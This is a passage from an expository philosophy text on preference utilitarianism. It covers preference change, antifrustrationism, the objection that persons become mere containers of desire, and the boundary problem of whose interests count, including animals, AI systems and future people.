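Heathwood, whose own theory is summative, doubts both examples. If you badly want an injection and know that you are getting it, it is hard to imagine feeling no pleasure at all, and the drug then seems much like a morning coffee. It is also unclear why an injection isn't a part of your life that you can consider as a whole. A life twice as long as the fifty-year one and 95 per cent as good each year seems better. If we repeat that step often enough, we reach the very long, dull life. These replies weaken Parfit's examples, although the coffee comparison is imperfect because most coffee drinkers don't wish that they didn't want coffee.

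### Replacing a person's attachments

A global theory faces a harder problem when a change also affects what someone wants from life as a whole. Parfit gives the mild example of choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He would be glad of either choice. Since the two evenings can't each be better than the other, he compares how strong his preferences would be. If he would be only mildly glad that he went to the party but very glad that he stayed in, reading would give him the better evening.

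Arneson's pill raises the same question about a whole life. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, has friends and family, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove his current desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If he took it, his desires would be better satisfied over his lifetime. He now prefers his present life, but after taking the pill he would prefer the new one. If that later preference would be stronger than his present one, comparing their strengths, as Parfit does, seems to favour taking the pill.

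It is hard to believe that Arneson's friends would have no reason to be sorry for his sake if he took the pill by accident. But that would follow if we said instead that the two lives are too different to compare.

Rawls objected that people who accept a theory based on desire must be prepared to give up their attachments and loyalties whenever this would bring greater overall satisfaction. Brian Barry replied in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989) that this follows only if the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible, rather than to satisfy the desires people already have. Barry mentions a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him in the body of a rock star, while somebody else takes over his home and his wife. Barry thinks the songwriter is right to complain, because he wanted to write hit songs while keeping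 his own life.

In *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, Goodin (1991) replies to Barry, agreeing that it is unattractive to maximise the satisfaction of wants for its own sake, as if wants mattered morally apart from the people who have them. He thinks preference utilitarians should care about how people's lives go, including whether they fulfil their projects. This view handles policies that change preferences better than a simple count of satisfied wants does. If a town advertised a hobby that everyone could easily afford, it could create thousands of satisfied wants without improving anyone's life much. But Goodin's answer doesn't by itself settle which of two lives goes better for someone who would have different projects in each.

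Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the view that people can benefit only from the satisfaction of their existing desires "reactive", and the view that they also benefit from acquiring new satisfied desires "proactive". He argues that every general version of the reactive view he considers has significant problems. On the reactive view, a man who has never tasted pineapple wouldn't benefit from discovering that he loves it. Schools would also be hard to justify, since much of what they do for children is give them new interests.

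Your existing desires can even give you a reason to get rid of them. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (Macintosh 1993) gives an example in which you have no marbles and want as many of mine as possible. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. Five is better than none by your original preference, so Macintosh thinks it is rational to change it. He thinks it would be rational even to come to hate marbles, if I would then force five on you. Macintosh is discussing rational choice. Applied to welfare, the second result would be very odd, because you would spend your days with five marbles you hated.

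Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems right to satisfy someone by changing her preferences instead of the world. For example, a friend may do this by helping her get over a man who will never love her.

### Antifrustrationism

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, a new desire adds nothing to a person's welfare if it is satisfied and lowers it if it is frustrated. The daily injections in Parfit's example would therefore count for 0 instead of 8, and only the frustrated wish not to be an addict would remain. The new love of television in Arneson's example wouldn't count in favour of the pill either.

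A drawback of antifrustrationism is that satisfied desires never make a life better than one without any desires. On this view, someone who loved her family, finished her novel and once missed a train she wanted to catch would have a worse life than someone who never wanted anything. Antifrustrationism could also favour Arneson's pill if some of his present desires would otherwise go unsatisfied. He might want to write a great book of philosophy and fail, whereas a desire to watch television would probably be satisfied.

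### Four ways to deal with Fay

Fay's case shows how these rules differ. When she still wanted a practice room, that desire had a strength of 10, and her desire that the town not interfere with her tastes had a strength of 3. The council could build the room, refuse, run a programme that removes her desire for it, or run one that replaces that desire with a love of television. Her desire for television would have a strength of 20, and she could easily satisfy it at home.

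The table scores desires as in the drug example. The summative rule counts each desire only while Fay has it. The reactive rule counts the desires she has now, even if she later loses them. The antifrustrationist rule works like the summative one, except that it scores satisfied desires as zero.

| Option | Summative | Reactive | Antifrustrationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the room | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 0 |
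| Refuse | −10 + 3 = −7 | −10 + 3 = −7 | −10 |
| Remove her wish | −3 | −10 − 3 = −13 | −3 |
| Replace her wish | 20 − 3 = 17 | −10 − 3 = −13 | −3 |

The summative rule favours replacing Fay's wish, even if she begged the council not to. The reactive rule favours building the room, but gives no weight to the pleasure she would take in television or to any other interest a programme might give her.

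The antifrustrationist rule also favours building the room, but only because Fay objects to interference. If she didn't, removing her wish would be just as good as building the room, and probably cheaper. Even with her objection, the rule ranks removing the wish above refusing her request. Removing the wish comes close to giving people tranquillisers, which Elster rejected.

A global theory gives a clear answer if Fay would want her old interest back after either programme, as Parfit's addict wants to be cured. If she would be delighted with her new life, the answer depends on whether we ask her before or after the change. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, holds that each person should, as far as is reasonable, be able to recognise a public standard of welfare as covering what she wants for herself. Before the programme, Fay would recognise a standard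 that gave great weight to music, but afterwards she might not.

The council could also get much the same result without the removal programme, by refusing Fay until her wish faded. Under the reactive rule, this would count against the council only if the clerk went by what Fay wanted before the refusals began. The clerk could keep Fay's old forms for this purpose, but if she always went by the oldest form, she would also hold people to wishes they had outgrown.

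## The objection that persons become containers of desire

Even if the clerk knew what each resident wants after reflection, ignored grudges, and had a common scale that nobody disputes, some critics would object to her giving each resident a number and adding up the numbers. They say that this treats the residents as mere containers. In their view, the clerk cares how much satisfied desire there is in the town, but not about the people who have it.

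Philosophers have used the image of persons as containers of desire to make several different complaints. A critic may mean that adding up satisfied preferences leaves out too much about people, merges their lives into one, treats them as having no firm commitments, or allows one person to replace another. A preference theorist can answer some of these complaints more easily than a hedonist can, but has more difficulty with others.

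### What the numbers leave out

Sen and Williams compare persons to petrol tanks to make a point about information. Someone who studies a country's fuel consumption needs to know how much petrol goes into the tanks, and has no further interest in any particular tank. Sen and Williams assume that every moral principle makes some facts irrelevant. Under utilitarianism, the only relevant fact about a person is her utility, which excludes her attachments, her plans and her own actions. If these matter in ways that her utility doesn't reflect, utilitarianism excludes too much.

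A preference utilitarian could answer that the clerk hasn't ignored Ann's plans, because they are the reason the garden gets 10 points. Sen and Williams accept that a person's utility usually depends on her aims and attachments, but they object that a utilitarian values these only for their effect on the total.

Sen and Williams consider a more modest role for desire, in which nothing matters unless somebody desires it, but how much it matters depends on something else. The clerk could then give Ben's wish for a workshop more weight than an equally strong wish to see Ann lose. The awkward consequence is that freedom of worship could matter greatly as long as one resident wanted it slightly, then stop mattering at all when she lost interest. They also mention a deeper objection, that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Someone living under a harsh regime, for example, may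 not have the courage to want freedom.

This objection is weaker against preference theories than against hedonism. If Fay wants to write a good cello sonata, a preference theorist cares whether she succeeds, not only how she feels. But much of this advantage disappears when the clerk adds up the points. Ten points for a sonata then count as much as ten points for a garden, and the clerk doesn't need to know which points came from which.

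The argument is also incomplete. Every principle ignores some facts, and Sen and Williams themselves say that Kantian ethics neglects personal attachments, as utilitarianism does. A critic therefore has to show that a particular missing fact matters. The most important candidate is the fact that the gains and losses being added up belong to different people.

### One person's prudence extended to a town

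Ann might spend a wet Saturday digging, losing 3 points, so that she can enjoy the garden all summer and gain 10. If the town makes Cal dig instead, he loses 3 and she gains 10. The net gain is 7 either way, but Cal gets nothing in return.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians treat the second case like the first, because they extend to a whole society a principle of choice that suits one person. His objection can be set out as follows:

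1. It is reasonable for a person to accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain to herself, because the gain makes up for the loss.
2. If the gain goes to somebody else, it doesn't make up for her loss.
3. Utilitarians judge both cases by the same rule, which is to choose the larger total.
4. Utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

This objection is the best-known appeal to the separateness of persons, the claim that the boundary between lives matters morally, so one person's gain does not simply make up for another's loss.

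Not every utilitarian argues the way Rawls describes. Harsanyi's theorem relies on the Pareto principle and doesn't assume that a society is like one large person. But it requires the observer to rank lotteries for the group by the same axioms that apply to an individual. Diamond objected that this requirement gives no weight to whether each person has a fair chance.

Hare saw no problem with extending prudence to other people. For him, equal concern for everyone means giving their interests the weight that a prudent person gives her own present and future interests. Someone can do this while knowing that Ann and Cal are separate people.

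Utilitarians can also point out that nearly everyone accepts some uncompensated losses. A tax on high incomes that pays for hospitals takes money from people who may never get it back, and Rawls's own principles could require taxes of this kind. So the fact that Cal isn't compensated doesn't by itself show that the town has wronged him. A critic needs to say which uncompensated losses are unjustified.

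Scanlon (1982), in *Contractualism and utilitarianism*, locates the merging more precisely, in Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, the one from an impartial observer. Harsanyi starts from the idea that a moral principle must be acceptable from everyone's point of view, but ends by asking which principle offers the best prospects to a self-interested chooser who doesn't know who she is. Scanlon accepts the starting point but thinks that what one person would gamble on is a different question from what everyone could reasonably accept.

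The two questions can have different answers. Imagine a society of ten people that has to choose between these principles:

| Principle | Nine people get | One person gets | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | 10 | 91 |
| E | 80 each | 80 | 80 |

A chooser who had an equal chance of being anyone, and cared only about her expected welfare, would choose A. But the person who gets 10 under A may never have had a chance of getting 100. She can complain that she would have 80 under E, while each of the others would give up only 20. Scanlon thinks A's higher average isn't enough to answer her complaint. He makes a similar criticism of Rawls, who also reduced the choice of principles to one self-interested person's decision behind a "veil of ignorance", though that person followed a more cautious rule.

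The complaint about merged lives applies to any theory that adds up welfare, whether welfare consists of pleasure or satisfied desire. It is more awkward for a preference theorist who gets her common scale from extended preferences, because she needs one imagined chooser even to compare Ann's gain with Cal's loss. A hedonist who could measure pleasure in the brain could make the comparison without imagining that anyone lived both lives.

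### Persons without commitments

Rawls (1982), in *Social unity and primary goods*, raises a separate objection to comparisons of this kind. He imagines a society in which everyone agrees on a public ranking of people's overall situations. Arrow had described such a ranking with the function

w = u(x, y),

though he didn't endorse the form of utilitarianism based on it. Here w is a person's overall satisfaction, and x is her circumstances, including her possessions, rights and opportunities. Everything about her that affects her satisfaction goes into y, including her abilities, tastes and ultimate aims. Only her sense of justice and other moral feelings are left out.

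Because Ann's aims are part of y, she can move up the ranking by changing them. Suppose the function gives 60 to Ann as a gardener with a garden, and 70 to Ann as a keen woodworker with a workshop. Everyone in this society would rather be in the second position, including Ann while she still loves gardening. Rawls's argument is roughly this:

1. To compare people by this standard, citizens must share one ranking of every combination of circumstances and character.
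2. Anyone who shares the ranking would prefer a higher place in it, even if she would have different aims and loyalties there.
3. Someone who would give up any of her aims for a higher place isn't really committed to them.
4. The standard therefore pictures citizens as having no commitments of their own.

Rawls calls such people "bare persons". Arrow was uneasy about the ranking too, because he thought reducing someone to a list of qualities denied that person's individuality.

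Rawls doesn't think real citizens share such a ranking. He describes a society in which one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while another values self-discipline and the excitement of competition. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful. They have no shared basis for judging whose life is going better, but they might agree on fair principles for distributing what he calls primary goods, which are things people need whatever their aims, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Under these principles, a citizen can't claim a larger share just because she wants something badly.

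A utilitarian might reply that Rawls also expects people to change their aims, since he makes citizens responsible for adjusting them to the share of primary goods they can expect. But he demands much less. A nature lover who gives up her plan for a private forest because she has no fair claim to the land still loves nature, whereas a bare person would give up loving nature and love rivalry instead if the ranking put rivalry higher.

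According to Rawls, the idea of a bare person makes psychological sense only to a hedonist such as Sidgwick. A hedonist may not mind the idea, since he can think of every aim as a means to agreeable feelings. It is more embarrassing for a preference theorist, who began with what people want, because Ann, for example, wants a garden rather than a higher place in a ranking of possible Anns.

The preference theorist can avoid the charge by basing her common scale on something else. Equalising people's ranges, for example, doesn't assume Ann would exchange her aims for others. But the theorist must also reject the summative rule that favoured replacing Fay's love of music with a love of television. Although that rule doesn't assume Fay would welcome the change, it lets the council treat her as if she had no commitments worth keeping.

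### Replacing one person with another

Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, compares the utilitarian's view of individuals to a view of cups that hold sweet or bitter liquids. The liquids have value, but the cups have none. Regan, who wanted to abolish commercial animal farming, thought that people and many animals have value in themselves. Applied to preference utilitarianism, his objection runs as follows:

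1. Only satisfied desire is valuable for its own sake.
2. A person therefore matters only because she has desires that can be satisfied.
3. If someone painlessly killed her and created another person with at least as much satisfied desire, the world would lose nothing of value.
4. It would therefore be no worse to replace her than to let her live.

The utilitarian Peter Singer accepted something like this conclusion for beings with no idea of their own future. In *Practical Ethics*, he argued that most people are different because they want to go on living and have plans that death would frustrate.

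This answer suits a preference theory better than hedonism. Suppose the satisfied desires in the rest of a woman's life would be worth 500, and those in her replacement's life would be worth 600. If the figures for pleasure were the same, a hedonist would have to favour the replacement. A preference utilitarian can also subtract the frustration of the woman's present plans. If that counts as −200, killing and replacing her yields only 400, so it is better to let her live.

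However, a replacement whose life was worth 800 would still win, by 600 to 500. Hart made this kind of objection in a review of Singer's book. He saw no reason why newly created preferences couldn't outweigh someone's wish to live if other people's existing preferences can.

In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer considered a view much like antifrustrationism, which treats a new desire as a debt that satisfying it only cancels. On this view, a new person's satisfied desires give nobody a reason to create her. But almost everyone has some frustrated desires, so it would seem wrong to have even a happy child. Singer therefore suggested comparing a life to a difficult journey. Someone who has to stop halfway loses the hope and effort she has put into it, but if she never sets out, she has much less to lose. This helps to explain why death is worse than never existing, but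 not how much worse, so a good enough replacement might still outweigh the loss.

### Separate values of equal weight

Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that utilitarians can reject the container image without giving up utilitarianism. Chappell thinks they should first value pleasure or satisfaction only because it is good for someone. Suppose a woman became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob in itself. If she cared about Bob, she would no longer have the same reason to relieve it, but if she only wanted there to be less pain in the world, she would still want to relieve it. Chappell thinks a utilitarian should care about Bob, as the woman does in the first case.

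Even then, she might care only about the total. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people. Since the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a 20-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with Connie. Her only basic desire is to maximize total welfare, so she sees each victim as a means to that end.

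He calls Connie's view token-monistic utilitarianism, because it recognises only one thing as valuable for its own sake. He prefers token-pluralistic utilitarianism, which treats each person's welfare as a separate thing worth wanting for its own sake, while giving everyone's welfare equal weight. Someone who held this view would have a separate desire for each victim to live. She would feel torn, as an art lover might if she could save a great painting or an equally great sculpture, but not both.

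The difference also affects how she thinks about losses. A man who invests 5 dollars to earn 10 has nothing to regret, because he only wanted more money. But if the town makes Cal dig so that Ann can have her garden, his lost Saturday is still regrettable for his sake, even if Ann's gain is larger. Chappell concludes that people can weigh one life against another without treating either as a mere means.

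This is a good answer to the claim that utilitarians must regard persons as interchangeable, because it treats a person as more than a place where valuable things happen. But it changes what a utilitarian should feel more than what she should do. She would still choose principle A and would still, with regret, replace the woman with someone whose life would be much better. Chappell accepts that people may object to utilitarian verdicts on other grounds. He also suggests that death is bad partly because it interrupts important plans. Hedonism would have to add this consideration, but a preference theory already counts it.

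Chappell allows that we may treat one person's interests at different times as interchangeable, even if we don't treat different people's interests this way. A preference theorist should be careful with this claim, because if Fay's love of music and her later love of television were interchangeable, the council could replace one with the other and have nothing to regret.

People who don't yet exist raise a further difficulty. A utilitarian can't want a happy life for the sake of a particular child who will never exist. Chappell suggests that a utilitarian can still want Bill to have a happy child and, separately, want Max to have one, perhaps for the sake of the world. Critics who suspect that utilitarians care more about the world's stock of welfare than about persons may take this as an admission that they do.

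### Good for people or good for the world

In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader takes up that suspicion by distinguishing personal good, which is what is good for someone, from impersonal good, which is what makes the world better. Many utilitarians recognise both but convert each person's welfare into an amount of impersonal good before adding it up. Bader thinks they take account of what is good for people without caring about it in the right way. He compares them to someone who sees that a painting is beautiful but appreciates its beauty only because it raises the painting's price.

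Personal and impersonal good can conflict when a choice affects how many people will exist. Suppose ten people could have a welfare of 80 each, or they could be part of a population of a thousand with a welfare of 1 each. The totals are 800 and 1,000, so an impersonal utilitarian prefers the larger population. Derek Parfit pointed out that, similarly, the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. But the original ten would lose nearly all their welfare, and the others would not have been worse off if they had never existed.

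Using the average instead of the total doesn't solve the problem. If everyone in a population had a welfare of −10, adding someone with a welfare of −5 would raise the average, even though her life would be bad for her. Bader also doubts that we can answer the container charge by saying that welfare is good for the world because it is good for someone. The larger population has more impersonal good without being better for anybody.

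His solution is to drop impersonal good and add up personal good directly. This may seem impossible, because Ann gains and Cal loses, and neither of their points of view includes both the gain and the loss. Bader replies that we can judge what is better for Ann and Cal together, from what he calls a plural point of view. This judgement is about the two of them, not about the world as a further thing. It is impartial because the result doesn't change if they swap places. Welfare levels of 10 for Ann and 0 for Cal are exactly as good as 0 for Ann and 10 for Cal.

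Bader applies this method only to outcomes with the same number of people. One such outcome is at least as good as another if its total personal good is at least as great. He refuses to compare outcomes with different numbers because he denies that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Such a comparison would need two lives, and a person who never exists has no life to compare.

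This gives Bader a partial answer to replaceability. If someone kills a woman and creates a replacement, two people will have lived instead of one, so his theory can't rank the replacement as better or worse. But if a couple could conceive either of two children, the same number of people would live either way, and his theory would favour the child whose life would go better. Possible people remain interchangeable in that sense, whether their welfare consists of pleasure or satisfied desire.

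### Comparing complaints one at a time

Neither reply helps the person who gets 10 under principle A. Chappell's utilitarian would regret her position, and Bader's would consider what was better for all ten people together, but both would rank A above E. Her complaint about merged lives is the part of the container objection that remains unanswered, and it is as serious for a hedonist as for a preference theorist.

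Scanlon builds an alternative to utilitarianism around complaints like hers. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". "Informed" rules out agreement based on false beliefs, and "unforced" rules out agreement that people accept only because their bargaining position is weak.

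He asks what people could reasonably reject, not what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might reasonably accept a terrible burden for everyone else's sake, though it might also be reasonable to refuse. Desdemona's willingness to take less cake therefore wouldn't remove her claim to half. Sobel's autonomy principle, by contrast, would let her decide which of her concerns received weight.

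Scanlon doesn't weigh desires by their strength. A desire can be strong and perfectly rational, like the man's desire to build a monument, and still give other people no reason to help satisfy it. So contractualists need an account of which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi lacked one too, and Scanlon says it has to come from moral argument. Scanlon also doesn't try to define "reasonably" in simpler terms, so a critic may suspect that the test depends on moral judgements it was supposed to explain.

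Contractualists pay special attention to whoever would do worst under a principle, but they don't always have to favour that person. In the earlier example, the person with 10 has a strong complaint because she is very badly off and would gain 70 under E, while each of the others would lose only 20. If she had 75 under A, her complaint would be much weaker.

This way of comparing complaints has trouble accounting for the number of people affected. If a rescuer can save either one person or five others, each of the six has the same complaint about being left to die. Comparing their complaints one at a time gives no reason to save the five rather than the one. In 1982, Scanlon called his method "non-aggregative" and left open whether numbers should matter. He later argued that they could break ties, because otherwise an additional person in the larger group would make no difference to the decision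 and could object that the rescuer had ignored her life.

In the forum post *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that this doesn't go far enough. He imagines Amy, who separately wants each person to flourish, and Jim, whose only moral desire is for the worst-off position to be as good as possible. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering once he finds somebody worse off, while Amy still cares, so five deaths are worse to her than one. Chappell compares this to wanting both a walk and a dessert. Someone who wants each for its own sake would rather have both, while someone who just wants a treat may be content with either. He concludes that only views that add up harms give each person independent weight.

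The argument is persuasive against Jim, but Scanlon doesn't hold Jim's view. A contractualist can care about each of the five and still refuse to impose a terrible loss on one person to give many people a tiny benefit. Caring about people separately explains why more deaths are worse, but it doesn't by itself show that we should simply add those concerns together. Chappell would reply that if one person's presence reduces the weight we give another, we aren't valuing them independently.

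In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon gives the example of Jones, who has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Saving him from an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a huge number of people are enjoying. Most people think we should help Jones no matter how many are watching. But if we add up pleasures or satisfied desires, enough viewers would outweigh him, unless we filter out or discount their small gains.

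Parfit thought that refusing to add up small benefits leads to a worse problem. Suppose that for each person in a community of 1,051,201, we can either give her an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. If we compare individual complaints, we choose the year every time, because a year seems much more important than a minute. Everyone then gains one year. But if we had chosen the minutes every time, each person would have gained 1,051,200 minutes, which is two years.

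A contractualist could answer that people should compare policies rather than single choices. Nobody would have a reason to reject the policy of giving minutes, because everyone would gain more from it. But the right choice would then depend on how many similar choices would follow, and Parfit thought a fundamental moral principle shouldn't depend on that. If the choice arose only once, the person who missed out on a year could still object that nobody else would have lost more than a minute.

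## Who is counted

The clerk next receives a letter from a woman in the neighbouring town. She is also named Eve, but she is not the resident who thinks the town took the plot unlawfully. She builds furniture in a cramped kitchen and wants the workshop with a strength of 5. Counting her preference would change the result from 10 points to 7 for the garden to 12 to 10 for the workshop.

The clerk could ask the residents to vote on whether to count Eve. But her neighbours might ask to vote too, and as Baum pointed out, somebody must decide who votes before any vote can begin. It wouldn't help to look for an electorate that endorses itself, because there may be several. If only the residents vote, they may decide that only residents count, and if both towns vote, they may decide that both towns count.

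### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. The Good Friday Agreement went to a referendum there and in the Irish Republic, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. A unionist might have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. A nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and voting could not settle their disagreement about who should vote.

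Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't solve the problem of who should have a vote, and the political scientist Robert Dahl thought much the same. Arrhenius is more optimistic because he distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as sharing power fairly. People can't use the method until they know who the voters are, but they might be able to use the ideal to work out who the voters should be. If so, they have to argue for a boundary around the electorate instead of voting on it, and some boundaries may be easier to defend than others.

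In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes three main proposals. They would give a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties, to people subject to the decision, or to people it affects.

A membership test would probably leave Eve out. Goodin (2011) objects in *Democratically Binding* that if a community may draw its boundary however it likes, then denying the vote to women, the working classes or Aboriginal Australians was not undemocratic. A defender of membership could answer that these people already belonged to the community in every way except the vote. That seems right, but it relies on some other test of belonging, such as living under the community's laws or having a stake in what it does.

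Geography may be a stand-in for how much people affect one another. In a paper collected in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Goodin argues that it once made sense to vote with the people nearby because they were the people one dealt with most. Now that people's actions regularly affect others far away, he thinks the same reasoning supports extending the vote across borders.

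A rule that counts everyone subject to a decision works well in some cases. It would have given suburban commuters a vote in Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, which was open only to city residents even though commuters would also have to pay. But a tourist also has to obey local traffic laws, and few people think she should help to write them. The rule might also give foreigners a vote on a law that keeps them out, since the law coerces them. And it leaves out people whom a decision harms without commanding them to do anything, such as villagers downstream of a town that empties its sewage into the river.

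### Who is affected depends on what is decided

The all-affected principle would give the villagers a say, and apparently Eve too. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, note that any complete version must specify which interests it covers and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them.

Because of the word "actually", the principle can be satisfied whether or not the clerk counts Eve. Suppose the garden would leave her life as it is, while the workshop would change it a great deal. If the clerk leaves her out, the garden wins, so the decision doesn't affect her and the clerk was right to leave her out. If the clerk counts her, the workshop wins, so the decision affects her and the clerk was right to count her.

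The clerk could instead count everyone whom any of the options would affect. But choosing which options to list also affects people. The town might have considered an incinerator whose smoke would drift over a third town, so leaving it off the list affected the people there. In 2007, Goodin argued that, to be coherent, the principle must cover everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Since some possible outcome of almost any decision would affect almost anyone, he concluded that ideally everybody in the world would have a vote on everything.

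Dahl mentioned a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl didn't think the idea absurd, but he worried about where the principle behind it might lead.

Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm. If people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. The votes would cancel out on average, but not every time. If a thousand outsiders each tossed a coin, the gap between the two sides would have a standard deviation of about 32 votes, which could easily outweigh the votes of three residents. Outsiders may also vote on a prejudice or a principle instead of their interests.

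A preference utilitarian avoids the problem of random votes, since a person who is indifferent between the garden and the workshop adds 0 to each. In principle she counts everyone in the world, though she can ignore most of them in practice. But she still has to decide whether to count distant people who have strong opinions about the plot and will never see it.

Another response is to restrict what a group may decide rather than enlarge the group. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that we have to settle at the same time who decides, which issues they decide, and where and to whom their decisions apply. The town might be allowed to choose between a garden and a workshop alone, but need its neighbours' agreement to build an incinerator. This would keep the electorate small while limiting what the town could do to outsiders. Eve would still have no vote, though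 perhaps she would have less reason to complain.

### Thieves and foreigners

Economists face a similar question when they add up a policy's costs and benefits. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that their profession had paid too little attention to whose benefits it counts. They named foreigners, illegal immigrants, criminals and fetuses as problem cases.

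Suppose a city could spend $500 on locks that would prevent the theft of goods worth $1,000 to their owners and $600 to the thieves. If an economist ignores the thieves' loss, the locks have a net benefit of $500. If she counts it, they have a net cost of $100, and she should advise the city not to buy them.

Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle such cases by looking at the method's underlying values. One of these is the compensation test, which favoured Ann's 100 dollars over Ben's 60. Taken literally, the test favours the thieves, because the owners would have to compensate them too. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, compared the question to the legal rule that a person must have standing to bring a case. This suggests excluding the thieves' gains, since no court would recognise their claim to the goods. The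 thieves themselves would still be counted, so if the city built a hospital, their health would matter as much as anyone else's.

Foreigners are a different case, because they may have done nothing wrong. Economists sometimes say that they count benefits and costs "to whomsoever they accrue", but in practice they mostly count those of their own nationals. Suppose a dam would bring a country 10 million dollars and cost farmers across the border 12 million. It passes a cost-benefit test if the farmers' losses are ignored, but fails if they count in full. A government may have special duties to its citizens, which could justify giving the farmers' losses less weight, but giving them no weight would need a further argument.

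Inconsistent treatment can also distort choices between domestic projects. If an analyst counts the time foreign visitors save on a new airport road, that road will look better than a rural road that only locals use.

Whittington and MacRae distinguish several ways to give a person standing. She may take part in the decision, or others may count her preferences. If she can't express any preferences, others may count her welfare, or someone she didn't choose may represent her. The clerk could therefore add Eve's 5 points to the total without letting her vote in the town's elections.

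### Interests without views, and views without interests

A person's interests concern how well her own life goes, while her views concern what the group should do. A doctor considers a baby's interests without asking for its opinion. A juror's opinion counts even though the verdict does not affect her life. This distinction matters in the hard cases that Baum discusses.

One question is whether to exclude people with cruel values, as some democracies take the vote from convicted criminals. If enough people had such values, a procedure that followed everyone's views might recommend atrocities. But somebody would have to decide whose values are cruel. Baum mentions Michel Foucault's history of madness, which shows how much ideas of mental illness have changed. Officials today could also mistake an unusual outlook for a depraved one. The mistake would do less damage if they discounted only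 the person's cruel views and still counted other interests, such as the interest that a murderer who enjoys other people's suffering has in getting his toothache treated.

Democracies usually do the same with children, counting their interests but not their views. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that leaving out their views can bias the result on questions where the generations disagree, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Children's interests are better protected than their views, since most parents know what their children need and want them to do well. Some reformers would give parents extra votes to cast for their children, though Goodin suspects that grandparents would be more impartial. Under either arrangement, a girl's family could use her vote for the garden even if she wants the workshop.

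Animals have interests too, at least if they can suffer. Baum considers robots that manage farms and learn their values only from people. These robots might continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse if they copied the managers rather than the farmhands who felt some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, and in an extreme case might set them free.

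It is much harder to say what an animal's views would be. A cow can't say what it wants, and although scientists can observe its behaviour or scan its brain, they don't know what it is like to be a cow. For a preference theorist, even the animal's interests depend on what it wants. She can infer from its struggles that it wants to escape pain, but she may not know whether it would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one. With fish and crayfish, she would first have to decide how strong the evidence is that they feel anything.

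Unlike a cow, an AI system might have views that are easy to obtain and interests that are in doubt. Baum suggests it may be possible to work out a system's values from its code. But a system that had goals and felt nothing might gain nothing from achieving them, like Heathwood's chess player who wins without enthusiasm. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard proposed that an AI system should have legal standing if it could interact in complex ways, was conscious of itself and could pursue the good of a group. According to Bowman, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg would require both agency and "patiency", which is roughly the capacity to have things go well or badly for oneself. They are uncertain whether AI systems will ever meet this standard.

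A utilitarian who ignored everyone's views and only promoted welfare would also have to decide whom to count, including whether cows, crayfish and machines have any welfare. Baum concludes that the choice of whom to include can matter more than the choice between following society's values and following a fixed moral theory.

### People who don't exist yet

Today's decisions will affect the interests of future people, but nobody can ask for their views. Since people tend to care less about the distant future, Baum thinks a procedure that consults only the living will probably neglect future people. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, because the Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years.

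Goodin considers appointing guardians for future generations. Guardianship works for young children because the guardian is close to the child, but people are less close to their more distant descendants. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, each person alive now will have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin gives the number as 256, which is the figure for eight generations.) Nobody can be expected to take a personal interest in so many strangers, each of whom has many other ancestors who are equally responsible. He therefore suggests imposing public duties to the future, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when the government breaks them. A majority could abolish the commissioner's post, but he thinks that would be undemocratic, because a democracy has a duty to protect the interests of those who are affected but can't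 vote.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now, except for the close descendants we ordinarily care about. If he is right, the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. A possible argument for his claim is that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, a different policy would have led to different people, so nobody alive then could say that the policy had made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. But it seems odd to conclude that a town may poison its groundwater as long as the poison takes two centuries to reach the wells.

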